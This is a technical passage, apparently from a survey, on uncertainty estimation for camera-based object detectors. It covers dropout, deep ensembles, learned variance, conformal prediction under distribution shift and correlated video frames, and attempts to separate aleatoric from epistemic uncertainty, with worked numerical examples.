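Gal accepts that dropout uncertainty is not calibrated, and compares it with the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, which depends on a covariance function that the modeller chooses. He suggests ranking each uncertainty value against those of the validation examples. A standard deviation of 5 is high if most validation examples have standard deviations between 0.2 and 2, but low if most have standard deviations between 10 and 15. He also points out that a fixed dropout rate does not fix the spread of the output, because later layers can stretch or compress the variation. This is a fair objection to extending the one-layer formula to deep networks, but it describes what a network could represent, which training may not find.

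In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) treat the fixed dropout rate as a defect and learn a rate for each layer. Their loss includes a term that pushes the rate towards 0.5, with a weight that shrinks as the dataset grows. With enough data, the term for fitting the data dominates and pushes the rate towards zero. Gradient-based training needs a smooth function, so they replace the binary choice to keep or drop a unit with a continuous value that is usually close to 0 or 1.

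They tested this on points from the line y = 2x + 8 with noise of standard deviation 1. As the number of points rose from 10 to 10,000, the spread across passes fell, the estimated noise approached 1, and the learned dropout rates fell from about 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. This answers the objection about the amount of data, at least in a simple case. Osband and colleagues note that there is still no guarantee of how close the result is to exact inference. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) adds that the learned version still works by switching units off, which limits the posteriors it can represent.

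Many developers instead choose the dropout rate by trial. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) reports that 0.1 worked best on CIFAR-10 but performed badly on ImageNet, where the experiments used 0.05. Tuning on validation images fits the spread of the predictions to the conditions in those images, so the validation result, not the derivation, is the evidence for the resulting uncertainty.

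Even exact Bayesian inference would not guarantee calibrated predictions on shifted inputs. If the prior and the noise model were correct, predictions would be calibrated on average even far from the training data, because the prior would describe how the true function behaves there. But nobody can verify such a prior for a network that takes images as input. Le Folgoc and colleagues separate uncertainty about a model's parameters from model discrepancy, the error that remains because no setting of the parameters matches the world. The posterior covers only parameter uncertainty, and dropout adds further error because it only approximates the posterior.

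### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed training several networks separately, five by default, on the same full training set. The networks differ in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. An optional step adds copies of the examples with small changes chosen to increase the loss. They also tried training each network on its own random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, but performance got worse.

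The ensemble averages the networks' class probabilities. For a box coordinate, each network outputs a mean and a variance, and the combined variance is the average of those variances plus the variance of the means. If two networks place an edge at 100 and 108 pixels, each with a standard deviation of 2, the ensemble predicts 104 with a variance of 4 + 16 = 20, or a standard deviation of 4.5.

Each network is trained with a proper scoring rule, usually the negative log-likelihood. Such a rule favours calibrated predictions, but its expected score is an average over the training distribution only. If that distribution contains no snow, predictions on snowy images do not affect the expected score.

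On any input, shifted or not, the log loss of an ensemble's averaged probability is never higher than the average log loss of its members, because log loss is a convex function of the probability. If two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct class, their average loss is 1.20, while the averaged probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69.

However, a better score does not imply better calibration. Suppose half of all candidate boxes are real, and two perfectly calibrated networks each assign every box a confidence of either 0.8 or 0.2, with independent errors. When both assign 0.8, the box is real 94% of the time, but the ensemble's confidence is still 0.8.

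Some researchers interpret the members of a deep ensemble as samples from a Bayesian posterior. Osband and colleagues showed that this is exactly true for a linear model with Gaussian noise when each member fits a freshly perturbed copy of the data, with a penalty that pulls its weights towards its own random draw from the prior. A standard deep ensemble omits both the perturbation and the prior. In linear regression with plenty of data, its members would all reach the same solution, so their spread would be zero however noisy the data were. The predictions of deep networks differ because training can end in many different solutions, so the size of the differences need not reflect how much evidence the data provide.

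Lakshminarayanan and colleagues prefer a non-Bayesian interpretation. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true and converges on it as data accumulate. An ensemble combines models, which can help when none of them is true. They also warn that even exact Bayesian averaging may not be robust under domain shift.

Ensemble members trained on the same data can also make similar errors. For any input, the members' average squared error equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance of their predictions. Suppose five networks place an edge at 103, 104, 105, 106 and 107 pixels, and the true edge is at 120. Their average squared error is 227, the sum of the squared error of the mean (225) and the variance (2). The variance is therefore the amount of squared error that averaging removes, and it does not bound the error that remains.

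Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, cite a fatal 2016 crash where a driver-assistance system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. If the training images contained few such trailers, all five networks in an ensemble could make the same mistake with little disagreement. Osband and colleagues describe a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. If every reward so far has been zero, every member of the ensemble may predict zero everywhere, including in situations the data do not cover.

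Adding a different fixed, random network to each ensemble member before training makes the members more likely to disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Each member learns to compensate for its random network on the training data, but the members can differ elsewhere. The size of their disagreement depends on the random networks the developer chose, so it doesn't necessarily match the size of the errors.

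### Learned variance

A network can also learn to predict its own error. Kendall and Gal train a network to output a variance v alongside each prediction μ, which takes only one pass per image. For a true value y, the loss is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood without its constant:

L = (y − μ)² / (2v) + ½ log v

Training needs no uncertainty labels, because the loss penalises a variance v that is too small or too large. In practice the network outputs log v, which avoids division by zero.

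For a group of examples that the network cannot distinguish, the variance v that minimizes the average loss is their mean squared error, E. The average loss is E/(2v) + ½ log v, and its derivative with respect to v, −E/(2v²) + 1/(2v), is zero when v = E. For errors of −6, −2, 2 and 6 pixels, the best variance is 20 square pixels, a standard deviation of about 4.5 pixels.

E includes any systematic error in μ as well as noise in the data, so the learned variance is not purely aleatoric. E is also measured on the training examples. If a network has overfitted and places boxes within 1 pixel of the correct position on the training images but is typically 4 pixels off on new ones, the loss is lowest at a standard deviation of about 1 pixel.

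The same loss weakens the training signal from hard examples. Its gradient with respect to the prediction μ has size |y − μ|/v. With v fixed at 1, an error of 20 pixels produces a gradient ten times as large as an error of 2 pixels. If v takes its best value for each example, 400 and 4, the gradients are 0.05 and 0.5, so the larger error produces a gradient only a tenth as large. Halving either error, with v adjusted to its new best value, lowers the loss by the same amount, log 2 or about 0.69.

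Kendall and Gal present this weighting as a strength because it reduces the influence of wrong labels. But the loss cannot distinguish a badly drawn box from a correct box around a pedestrian who is hard to see. When they tested depth estimation from single photographs on the Make3D dataset, a version of the loss based on absolute errors reduced the average relative error from 0.167 to 0.149, but the root-mean-square error, which depends more on large errors, barely changed, from 3.92 to 3.93. One would expect this pattern if the network improved mainly on easier pixels, though it does not prove that explanation.

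The derivation ties v to the squared error only on the training distribution, and nothing in the loss makes v rise on unfamiliar images. When Kendall and Gal applied their Make3D model to NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes, the average learned variance fell slightly, from 0.485 to 0.461, while the variance from Monte Carlo dropout rose from 2.78 to 4.87. They did not report depth errors on the indoor images, so the experiment does not show whether the dropout variance rose by the right amount.

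*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) describes raw learned variances in detectors as typically miscalibrated, and Küppers also found that common detectors tend to misstate their box uncertainty. Ries and colleagues therefore use the learned standard deviation only to set the relative widths of the intervals. A coordinate with twice the standard deviation gets an interval twice as wide, and the errors on a held-out calibration set determine the overall scale.

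## Conformal prediction: the guarantee and what breaks it

Conformal prediction turns a model's outputs into intervals or sets that contain the truth at a chosen rate. This guarantee holds for any network, however inaccurate, and for a finite number of examples. It mainly assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration and test examples together would not change their joint distribution. Images drawn at random from one source meet this assumption, but it fails when the calibration images come from clear days and the test image comes from a foggy one.

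### The procedure and its proof

Most work on detectors uses split conformal prediction, which leaves the trained network unchanged. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) sets out the steps. The developer chooses an error rate α and collects n labelled examples that were not used in training. For each example, the developer computes a residual, which measures how far off the prediction was, for example the distance in pixels between the predicted and true left edge of a car. The developer then sorts the residuals from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. That residual is the margin to add on both sides of every new prediction.

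With 99 residuals and an error rate of 10%, the position is (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest residual. If that residual is 7 pixels and the network predicts a new edge at pixel 412, the interval runs from 405 to 419.

To prove the guarantee, we add the unknown residual of the new image to the 99 known ones. If all 100 are exchangeable and no two are equal, the new residual is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is within the margin exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100. Ties can only raise this probability. The argument does not depend on the quality of the network, so the guarantee holds even for a poor detector, though its margins will be wide.

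The rule also sets a minimum amount of data. With 99 residuals and an error rate of 0.5%, the required position is 100, which is past the end of the list, so the only valid interval is infinite. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 examples.

The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets, but a developer has only one. If the examples are independent, the true coverage of a margin based on 99 residuals varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, which falls to about 1 point with 999 residuals.

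### From one edge to a whole box

A box has four coordinates, each with its own prediction interval. If each interval fails 10% of the time and the failures never coincide, 40% of boxes have at least one failure, so the guarantee for the whole box is only 60%. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error rate by four, to 2.5% per coordinate. This guarantees a 90% chance that all four intervals hold, however the four errors are related, but the intervals are wider than necessary when the errors tend to occur together.

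De Grancey, Adam and colleagues applied conformal prediction to pedestrian bounding boxes in *Object Detection With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2022). They preferred a fixed margin in pixels to one proportional to box size, because proportional margins would be too wide to be useful for pedestrians close to the camera, whose boxes are large.

In a study of signals on French railways, Andéol, Fel and colleagues replaced the four residuals of each box with the largest one, so that a single margin at the 10% level covers all four sides. For the detector DiffusionDet, this lowered coverage from 96% to 92%, closer to the 90% target, and made the boxes smaller. Cyusa Mukama (2024), in *(Smaller) bounding box prediction regions*, instead used a copula, a function that describes how the four residuals vary together.

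In *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024) found that margins of constant width covered large objects in the driving dataset BDD100K much less often than the target rate. They therefore divided each residual by the spread of an ensemble's predictions, just as Ries and colleagues divided by the learned standard deviation. If the calibrated multiplier is 2.5, an edge with a spread of 4 pixels gets a margin of 10 pixels. Scaling the margins this way made coverage more even across object sizes, but did not guarantee coverage for each size.

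The margin a box needs may also depend on the object's class, which the detector can get wrong. Timans and colleagues therefore construct a set of classes before the box interval. This set contains the true class at least 99% of the time. They calibrate a separate margin for each class and use the widest one in the set. For example, if the margins are 12 pixels for cars, 20 for trucks and 30 for buses, a detection with the set {car, truck} gets a margin of 20 pixels. With a 90% guarantee for the box, the joint guarantee is 0.99 × 0.90, or 89.1%.

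Multiplying the two rates assumes that the steps fail independently. Ries and colleagues object that distance and occlusion make both steps harder at once, but show that the product is still a valid lower bound if the two successes are positively correlated.

On COCO, with a 90% coverage target, the simplest intervals of Timans and colleagues covered 88–89% of boxes across four detectors. Intervals taken directly from a five-network ensemble covered 21%, and those from Gaussian YOLO, which learns a variance for each coordinate, covered 8%. The conformal intervals were much wider, averaging 55 pixels for Faster R-CNN compared with 12 for the ensemble of the same detector.

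All these figures cover only detections that match a real object, so they leave out missed objects. At run time, the car cannot identify which detections match. A detector can also look better by finding fewer objects. In the railway study, YOLOv5m needed the smallest margins, partly because it reported very few boxes.

### Conformal risk control and missed objects

Conformal risk control replaces the question of whether an interval contains the truth with a loss that the developer chooses. For missed objects, the loss of an image can be the share of its true objects without a matching detection above the confidence threshold. The developer adjusts a setting λ, where a higher λ means more cautious output, such as a lower threshold or a wider margin. The loss must lie between 0 and a maximum B and must never increase with λ. The rule is to take the smallest λ for which

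(n / (n + 1)) · R(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

where R(λ) is the average loss over n calibration images. With 99 images, a miss budget of 20% and B = 1, R(λ) can be at most 0.19/0.99, or 19.2%. The developer therefore picks the highest confidence threshold that misses no more than 19.2% of objects per calibration image on average.

The term B/(n + 1) assigns the unseen image the largest possible loss, B. If λ were chosen using that image's true losses instead, so that the average loss over all n + 1 images was at most α, then by exchangeability the new image's expected loss would also be at most α. Using B in place of the true loss never gives a smaller λ, and a larger λ cannot increase the loss, so the bound still holds.

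The budget applies to the share of objects missed in each image, averaged over all images. A detector could meet a 20% budget by missing every object in one image out of five and none in the others. Missing the only pedestrian in one image counts as much as missing all twenty cars in another. False alarms do not count toward the budget.

In the image-level part of the railway study, Andéol and colleagues kept the confidence threshold at 0.3 and enlarged the boxes to cover an average of 90% of the signals in each image. No margin achieved this for two of the three pretrained detectors, because an image with signals but no detections has none of its signals covered at any margin. YOLOv5m reached the target after further training on railway images, but its stretch, the study's measure of enlargement, was about 13, where 1 means an unchanged box. The same detector had a stretch of about 1.3 when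 only matched detections counted.

*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) also calibrates the confidence threshold. The first step sets this threshold, and the second sets the box margins and class sets for the remaining detections. Using the same images for both steps would normally invalidate the proof, because the threshold already depends on them. The method avoids this by calibrating the second step with a slightly stricter threshold than the one deployed. The stricter threshold leaves fewer boxes, so the margins have to be large enough for a harder case than the deployed one.

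They tested this on COCO, with 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. With a total budget of 10%, the average loss for the detector DETR was between 8.3% and 10.0%. The first step kept 19 to 26 boxes per image, although COCO images contain about seven objects on average. This step's loss compares the number of boxes with the number of objects and ignores their positions, so three boxes around trees would incur no loss in an image of three pedestrians. The second step pairs each true object with a remaining box and penalises poor coverage, so missed objects lead to larger margins.

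Taylor and colleagues reproduced the method and found that the official code misplaces YOLOv8x's boxes when it processes images of different sizes together. The detector's average precision fell from 45.1 with one image at a time to 10.7 with eight. In a smaller test, the fault raised the stretch from 1.24 to 4.70, close to the published 4.54, which suggests that the fault affected the published results. The published losses were still close to their budgets because calibration had compensated for the misplaced boxes with larger margins, so good coverage did not show that the detector worked properly.

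### Marginal and conditional coverage

The conformal guarantee is marginal, so it holds on average over all the conditions in the calibration data. Suppose 90% of the calibration objects appear by day and the intervals cover 95% of them, while the other 10% appear at night and the intervals cover 45%. Marginal coverage is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 90%, which meets a 90% target, but coverage on a drive entirely at night is only 45%.

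Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested conformal prediction on images of skin lesions. Overall coverage met its target, but the prediction sets contained the true class more often than the target rate for ordinary moles and less often for every other class, including melanoma.

Conditional coverage would require the chosen coverage rate to hold for every possible input. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, explain that this is generally impossible without strong assumptions or prediction sets too large to be useful. A practical compromise is to calibrate separately for groups such as object classes, weather conditions or times of day, but each group then needs its own labelled data. Combining eight classes, four kinds of weather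 and two times of day gives 64 groups, so 999 objects per group would require nearly 64,000 labelled objects, many of them in rare combinations.

### Coverage under shift

A detector's conformal guarantee can still hold under a shift between training and use, provided the calibration data come from the new conditions. For example, Ries and colleagues trained one detector on the driving dataset KITTI and another on BDD100K, and also applied the second to CODA, a driving dataset not used in its training. For each dataset, they repeatedly calibrated on a random 80% of the data and tested on the rest.

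They allowed a 10% error per coordinate, so the guarantee was only 60% per box. The table gives their results for constant margins and for margins scaled by the uncorrected learned standard deviation. IoU here compares the true box with the enlarged one.

| Dataset | Coverage, constant | Coverage, scaled | IoU, constant | IoU, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.75 | 0.72 | 75.0% | 80.4% |
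| BDD100K | 0.74 | 0.72 | 43.2% | 46.2% |
| CODA | 0.72 | 0.70 | 44.8% | 50.6% |

Across all variants, coverage ranged from 0.69 to 0.75. If errors on the four sides were independent and each occurred 10% of the time, coverage would be 0.9⁴, or 0.66, so errors on different sides tended to occur together. Ries and colleagues present CODA as a test under distribution shift, but they also use CODA images for calibration. The shift therefore affects the detector but leaves the calibration and test images exchangeable, so the result does not show whether margins calibrated on BDD100K would hold on CODA.

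Taylor and colleagues tested thresholds in conditions that differed from their calibration data. They used YOLOv8x and allowed it to miss at most 20% of objects. On DAWN, a set of traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand, a single threshold for all conditions missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded that limit in 98% of 200 random splits. A separate threshold for each condition kept every miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

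Their clear-day threshold for BDD100K also failed to meet the budget at night. Separate night thresholds met it but produced up to 117 false alarms per image. One reason for so many false alarms is that the detector missed 11–18% of objects even at the lowest score Taylor and colleagues kept, which left little room within a 20% budget. No threshold could meet a budget below that miss rate. Using separate thresholds also requires identifying the current conditions, and the camera-based weather estimators they tried could not reliably identify fog.

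This small study covers one detector and 889 usable DAWN images, 256 of which show fog. Taylor and colleagues found no earlier work that calibrated a camera detector's threshold for each weather condition. They cite a medical parallel, in which Hulsman and colleagues (2025) controlled missed nodules in lung scans. Meeting that guarantee produced 2.25 false alarms per scan for nodules that at least three readers had marked, but 118 per scan on the subset where readers agreed least.

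Mehrtens and colleagues also tested a change of image source directly, using a tumour-tissue classifier. Coverage fell below the target on images from two clinics absent from the training and calibration data. Coverage also failed when they changed only the class proportions. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage. This supports the explanation that coverage fails because the calibration data come from the wrong conditions, though the study concerns whole-image classification rather than detection.

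### Repairs and the information they require

Weighting gives more influence to calibration examples that resemble the new conditions. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes the standard form, which weights each example by its probability in the new conditions divided by its probability in the calibration data. If night images make up 10% of the calibration data but 50% of the images in use, each night image gets a weight of 5 and each day image a weight of 0.56. The developer must know or estimate this ratio, and the relationship between images and correct answers must stay the same. Weighting cannot correct for fog if the calibration data contain no foggy images.

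When data change gradually, a developer can give recent examples more weight without knowing the ratio, but must judge how quickly old examples lose their relevance. Taylor and colleagues cite tests by Farinhas and colleagues (2024) on artificial data with sudden changes, in which weighting reduced the miss rate from 24.6% to 19.6%, against a limit of 20%.

Adaptive updating adjusts the working error rate after each result. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, a failure lowers the working error rate by 0.9 percentage points and a success raises it by 0.1. Over a long run, the failure rate approaches 10% even when conditions change in unknown ways, but it can be much higher for a while after each change. The method also needs correctly labelled boxes after each prediction, which a car in traffic does not receive.

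Group-wise calibration requires examples from each group and a way to recognise the group at run time. A developer who cannot recognise the group could use the widest margin of any group. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested this worst-case method on classification with changing mixtures of 26 domains. Standard conformal prediction missed its target coverage on some mixtures. The worst-case method met the target on all of them but far exceeded it. Three methods designed to adapt to the mixture also met the target and exceeded it by less.

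Another approach is to calculate the most coverage that a shift could remove. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event, and coverage cannot fall by more than this distance. In the day-and-night example, changing the share of night objects from 10% to 50% gives a distance of 0.4, so coverage is at least 90% − 40% = 50%. This bound is loose, since the actual coverage would be 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 70%. Correia and Louizos (2025) also note in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* that estimating the distance is impractical without the probability densities of both distributions.

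One proposed method bounds the average loss of coverage over all target rates using optimal transport, which measures how far one distribution's values must move to match another's. The method can use unlabelled images from the new conditions because a classifier can compute the error score for every possible class, and the unknown true score must lie between the lowest and the highest. It learns weights for the calibration examples that make the bound as small as possible. Because the bound covers only the average, a small value does not guarantee 90% coverage at a 90% target. The method also needs a list of every possible answer, which does not exist for box coordinates or missed objects.

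In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) calibrate on unlabelled images, using the classifier's own predictions as labels. Their lower bound on coverage depends on the classifier's loss on the original data and on an assumed limit to how far the features of each class have moved. This limit is difficult to justify for weather that nobody has recorded. On datasets of small images, their method reduced the loss of coverage but produced larger prediction sets.

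Zhou and colleagues instead assume a small labelled dataset from the new conditions. They use part of it to train a second model that predicts where the original classifier will fail, and the rest for conformal calibration. The method requires no description of the shift and restores the marginal guarantee for the new conditions, but someone has to collect and label the images first.

### Correlated video frames

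Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 1,000 frames of the same parked van contain far less information than 1,000 separate scenes. If a developer randomly assigns frames to calibration and test sets, near copies end up in both. The measured coverage may then be close to its target, but it applies to other frames from the same videos, not to footage of a new street.

Andéol, Fel and colleagues extracted frames at least five seconds apart to avoid showing the same signal twice. Frames from one video can still share a camera, a railway line and the weather. Taylor and colleagues kept groups of near-duplicate images together when they split their data, which prevents the most obvious leakage.

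A stricter solution is to treat each video as one example and use its average loss. The railway dataset has 3,414 images but only 41 videos. With a 10% loss budget, calibrating on 1,914 separate images allows an average loss of 9.95%, while calibrating on all 41 videos allows only 7.8%. The guarantee would then apply to a new video if it is exchangeable with the other 41. The guarantee would still only limit the average loss over time, so a 10% failure rate in an hour of driving could mean six continuous minutes of failure in fog.

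## Tests of whether noise and ignorance can be told apart

An ensemble whose members also learn a variance gives two uncertainty estimates for each prediction. Developers usually interpret one as aleatoric uncertainty (noise) and the other as epistemic uncertainty (ignorance), and may use them to decide whether a detector needs a better view of the object or more training images. Researchers have therefore tested whether each estimate changes with its supposed cause.

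### Two ways to split the total

For a box coordinate, the split comes from the law of total variance. If ensemble member i predicts a mean μ_i and a variance σ_i², then

total variance = mean(σ_i²) + Var(μ_i)

The average predicted variance estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the predicted means estimates epistemic uncertainty. In the earlier example of two networks that placed an edge 8 pixels apart, the aleatoric part was 4 square pixels and the epistemic part was 16, so most of the total counts as epistemic. Kendall and Gal worked mainly with dropout. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori, 2022) extended their approach to ensembles and other methods that produce several predictions.

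For class probabilities, the usual measure is entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even choice between two classes. The split is

H(average prediction) = average H of the members + mutual information

The average entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the mutual information, which is zero when all members agree, estimates epistemic uncertainty. The table shows two pairs of networks that predict whether a box contains a pedestrian.

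| Members' probabilities | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 0 bits |

Both pairs average 0.5, so a planner that receives only the averaged score cannot distinguish them.

With two classes, the total uncertainty cannot exceed 1 bit. If the members' average entropy is 0.9 bits, at most 0.1 bits remain for disagreement, however unfamiliar the input is. Average entropy and disagreement should perhaps both be high for a blurred shape of an unfamiliar kind, but the formula does not allow this. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, question whether the two quantities should add up to a total.

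### How strongly the estimates correlate

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) applied the entropy split to 12 methods on two image classification datasets. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means that both put the images in the same order. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12 methods.

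Some correlation between noise and ignorance is genuine, because ambiguous images are relatively rare in ImageNet and networks are therefore trained on fewer of them. Mucsányi and colleagues put this unavoidable correlation at 0.45 or less and concluded that the formulas cause the rest. Their figure is uncertain because it relies on the models' own estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object to the test. If noise and ignorance occur together in a dataset, accurate estimates of them must correlate, so correlation alone cannot prove failure.

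Testing whether noise and ignorance can be told apart requires data with known uncertainty. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) kept the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets but generated the answers from known distributions of functions, with known noise. They could then calculate how uncertain an ideal learner would be at each input. The true noise and the true ignorance, measured as the spread of plausible functions, had an average rank correlation of 0.42. Estimates of the two correlated at 0.36 for an ensemble of neural networks and 0.50 for dropout, so most of that correlation was present in the data. For one tree-based method the correlation was 1.00, so it did not separate noise from ignorance at all.

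The estimates did less well when Wizgall and colleagues compared them directly with the true values. Across 17 methods, rank correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. Every method tracked the spread of plausible functions better than it tracked the model's expected excess error, which also includes bias. Because of that bias, a network too simple for its task can be confidently wrong even when the spread is small.

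Near-zero correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates is weak evidence that a method has separated noise from ignorance. In the tests by Wizgall and colleagues, the methods with the least excess correlation were not the most accurate. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) reports correlations of at most 0.082 in absolute value for detections in videos of pedestrians and dancers, but these videos come with no independent measure of ignorance. The aleatoric estimate rose as box overlap fell, which is encouraging. The epistemic estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.24 between the smallest and largest YOLOv8 models, so it depends on the detector as well as the scene.

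### Changing noise and knowledge separately

de Jong and colleagues altered one cause at a time. They retrained classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should change epistemic uncertainty and leave aleatoric uncertainty alone. In a separate experiment, they shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels, which should do the reverse.

With the entropy split, the epistemic estimate generally fell as the training set grew. But the aleatoric estimate usually rose, even though the images were no noisier. This is probably because a network trained on few images fits them completely and gives overconfident probabilities, which lowers its average entropy.

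For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.97 with the error rate when the amount of data changed, but almost none (0.015) when the label noise changed. The aleatoric estimate tracked label noise almost perfectly, but its correlation with the error rate also had an absolute value of 0.947 when only the amount of data changed. In this test, a change in the epistemic estimate therefore indicated a change in the amount of data, while a change in the aleatoric estimate could come from either the amount of data or the label noise. These results are averages over whole datasets, and de Jong and colleagues warn that they do not guarantee a correct split for any single image.

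Pretraining made the separation worse. Three networks that started from the same ImageNet weights and were trained further on CIFAR-10 gave very small epistemic estimates, and the aleatoric and epistemic estimates each had a correlation above 0.9 with the cause they should not track. De Jong and colleagues suggest that pretraining also affected the ImageNet results of Mucsányi and colleagues. Detectors commonly start from a pretrained backbone, so the result with pretraining is probably a better guide to their behaviour than the result for networks trained from scratch.

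### Unfamiliar inputs

Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori trained small networks on a wavy curve whose noise grew steadily as the input rose from 0 to 10, then tested them on inputs from 10 to 15. The true noise at 15 was about 1.5 times that at 10, but the learned variance stayed constant beyond 10 for both the ensemble and Flipout, a method that samples random weights. A plain network's learned variance happened to continue the trend, so the learned variance outside the training range depended on how each network extrapolated.

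Epistemic estimates can also miss unfamiliar inputs. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines and checked whether red wines received higher epistemic estimates. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a random red wine receives a higher estimate than a random white one (0.5 is chance). The two methods that had best matched the known uncertainty scored about 0.98. Among red and white wines equally far from the training data, these methods scored only 0.53 and 0.55. The neural network ensemble fell from 0.97 to 0.67 and became the best. By analogy, a detector that flags a flock of sheep as unfamiliar may not flag a person pushing a loaded bicycle, because each part of that scene is familiar.

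Mucsányi and colleagues suggest using separate tools for the two kinds of uncertainty. They paired an ordinary network's entropy with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.15. The distance also recognised corrupted images best, but the researchers had tuned it on the same corruptions at the same severity, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level.

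### Human disagreement as the reference

When ten people label the same image, the disagreement among their votes gives an estimate of its ambiguity that does not depend on any network. Mucsányi and colleagues compared uncertainty estimates with the entropy of such votes on ImageNet and found rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.46 for almost all methods.

Majority labels hide this ambiguity, because a video clip with votes of 6, 2 and 2 gets the same label as one with all ten votes for the leading expression. *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) found that four published models were well calibrated where annotators agreed and increasingly overconfident as they disagreed. Ensembles do not necessarily recover the missing information. In a text experiment, *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*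 (2026) reports a correlation of 0.785 between the aleatoric estimate and human disagreement when the model had an output trained on that disagreement, and 0.356 without it.

*Calibrating Probabilistic Object Detectors with Annotator Disagreement* (Tan, Addison and Li, 2026) applies the idea to detectors. It groups the boxes that different annotators drew around the same object, and counts an annotator who drew none as a vote for "background". If three of five annotators mark a pedestrian, one marks a cyclist and one marks nothing, the target probabilities are 0.6 for pedestrian, 0.2 for cyclist and 0.2 for background. A detector that gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has an error of 0.3, half the sum of the absolute differences. For position, a box interval at 80% confidence should contain 80% of the annotators' boxes.

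Their data were dental X-rays with five dentists per image, chest X-rays with three radiologists per image, and everyday photographs with 25 simulated annotators. They trained detectors on the vote shares and the spread of the boxes, then corrected the outputs with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases. Compared with ordinary likelihood training, the combined error for Faster R-CNN, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 41.2 to 34.8 on the dental images, from 37.7 to 35.0 on the chest images and from 41.5 to 37.0 on the photographs.

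Ensembles did slightly better in six of the nine combinations of detector and dataset. Tan and colleagues trained each member on labels from different annotators, so disagreement among the members partly reproduced disagreement among the annotators. The variance and entropy formulas would count that part as epistemic uncertainty, even though it comes from the ambiguity that annotator votes are supposed to measure. The same formulas can therefore measure different things depending on how the ensemble was built.

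Matching annotators is also a different goal from matching precision or IoU. On the photographs, the new Faster R-CNN had a LaECE0 of 14.6% against the original labels, while an ordinary one calibrated to IoU with isotonic regression had 10.2%. Tan and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement between annotators to differences in expertise and viewing conditions, so it is not pure noise. Annotators can also agree because they all overlooked the same dark figure. The study includes no driving data or tests under shift, so it supports the method mainly for familiar, ambiguous images.

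### The dispute over the two terms

Noise and ignorance are hard to tell apart partly because researchers define the terms differently. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains the entropy split by supposing that we fix one hypothesis about how inputs relate to answers, which removes epistemic uncertainty and leaves only aleatoric uncertainty. Since the hypothesis is unknown, the method averages over plausible ones. The split therefore depends on which hypotheses the model can represent and which inputs it receives. For example, a network given one frame may treat a half-hidden cyclist as irreducibly ambiguous, while one given the previous second of video may not.

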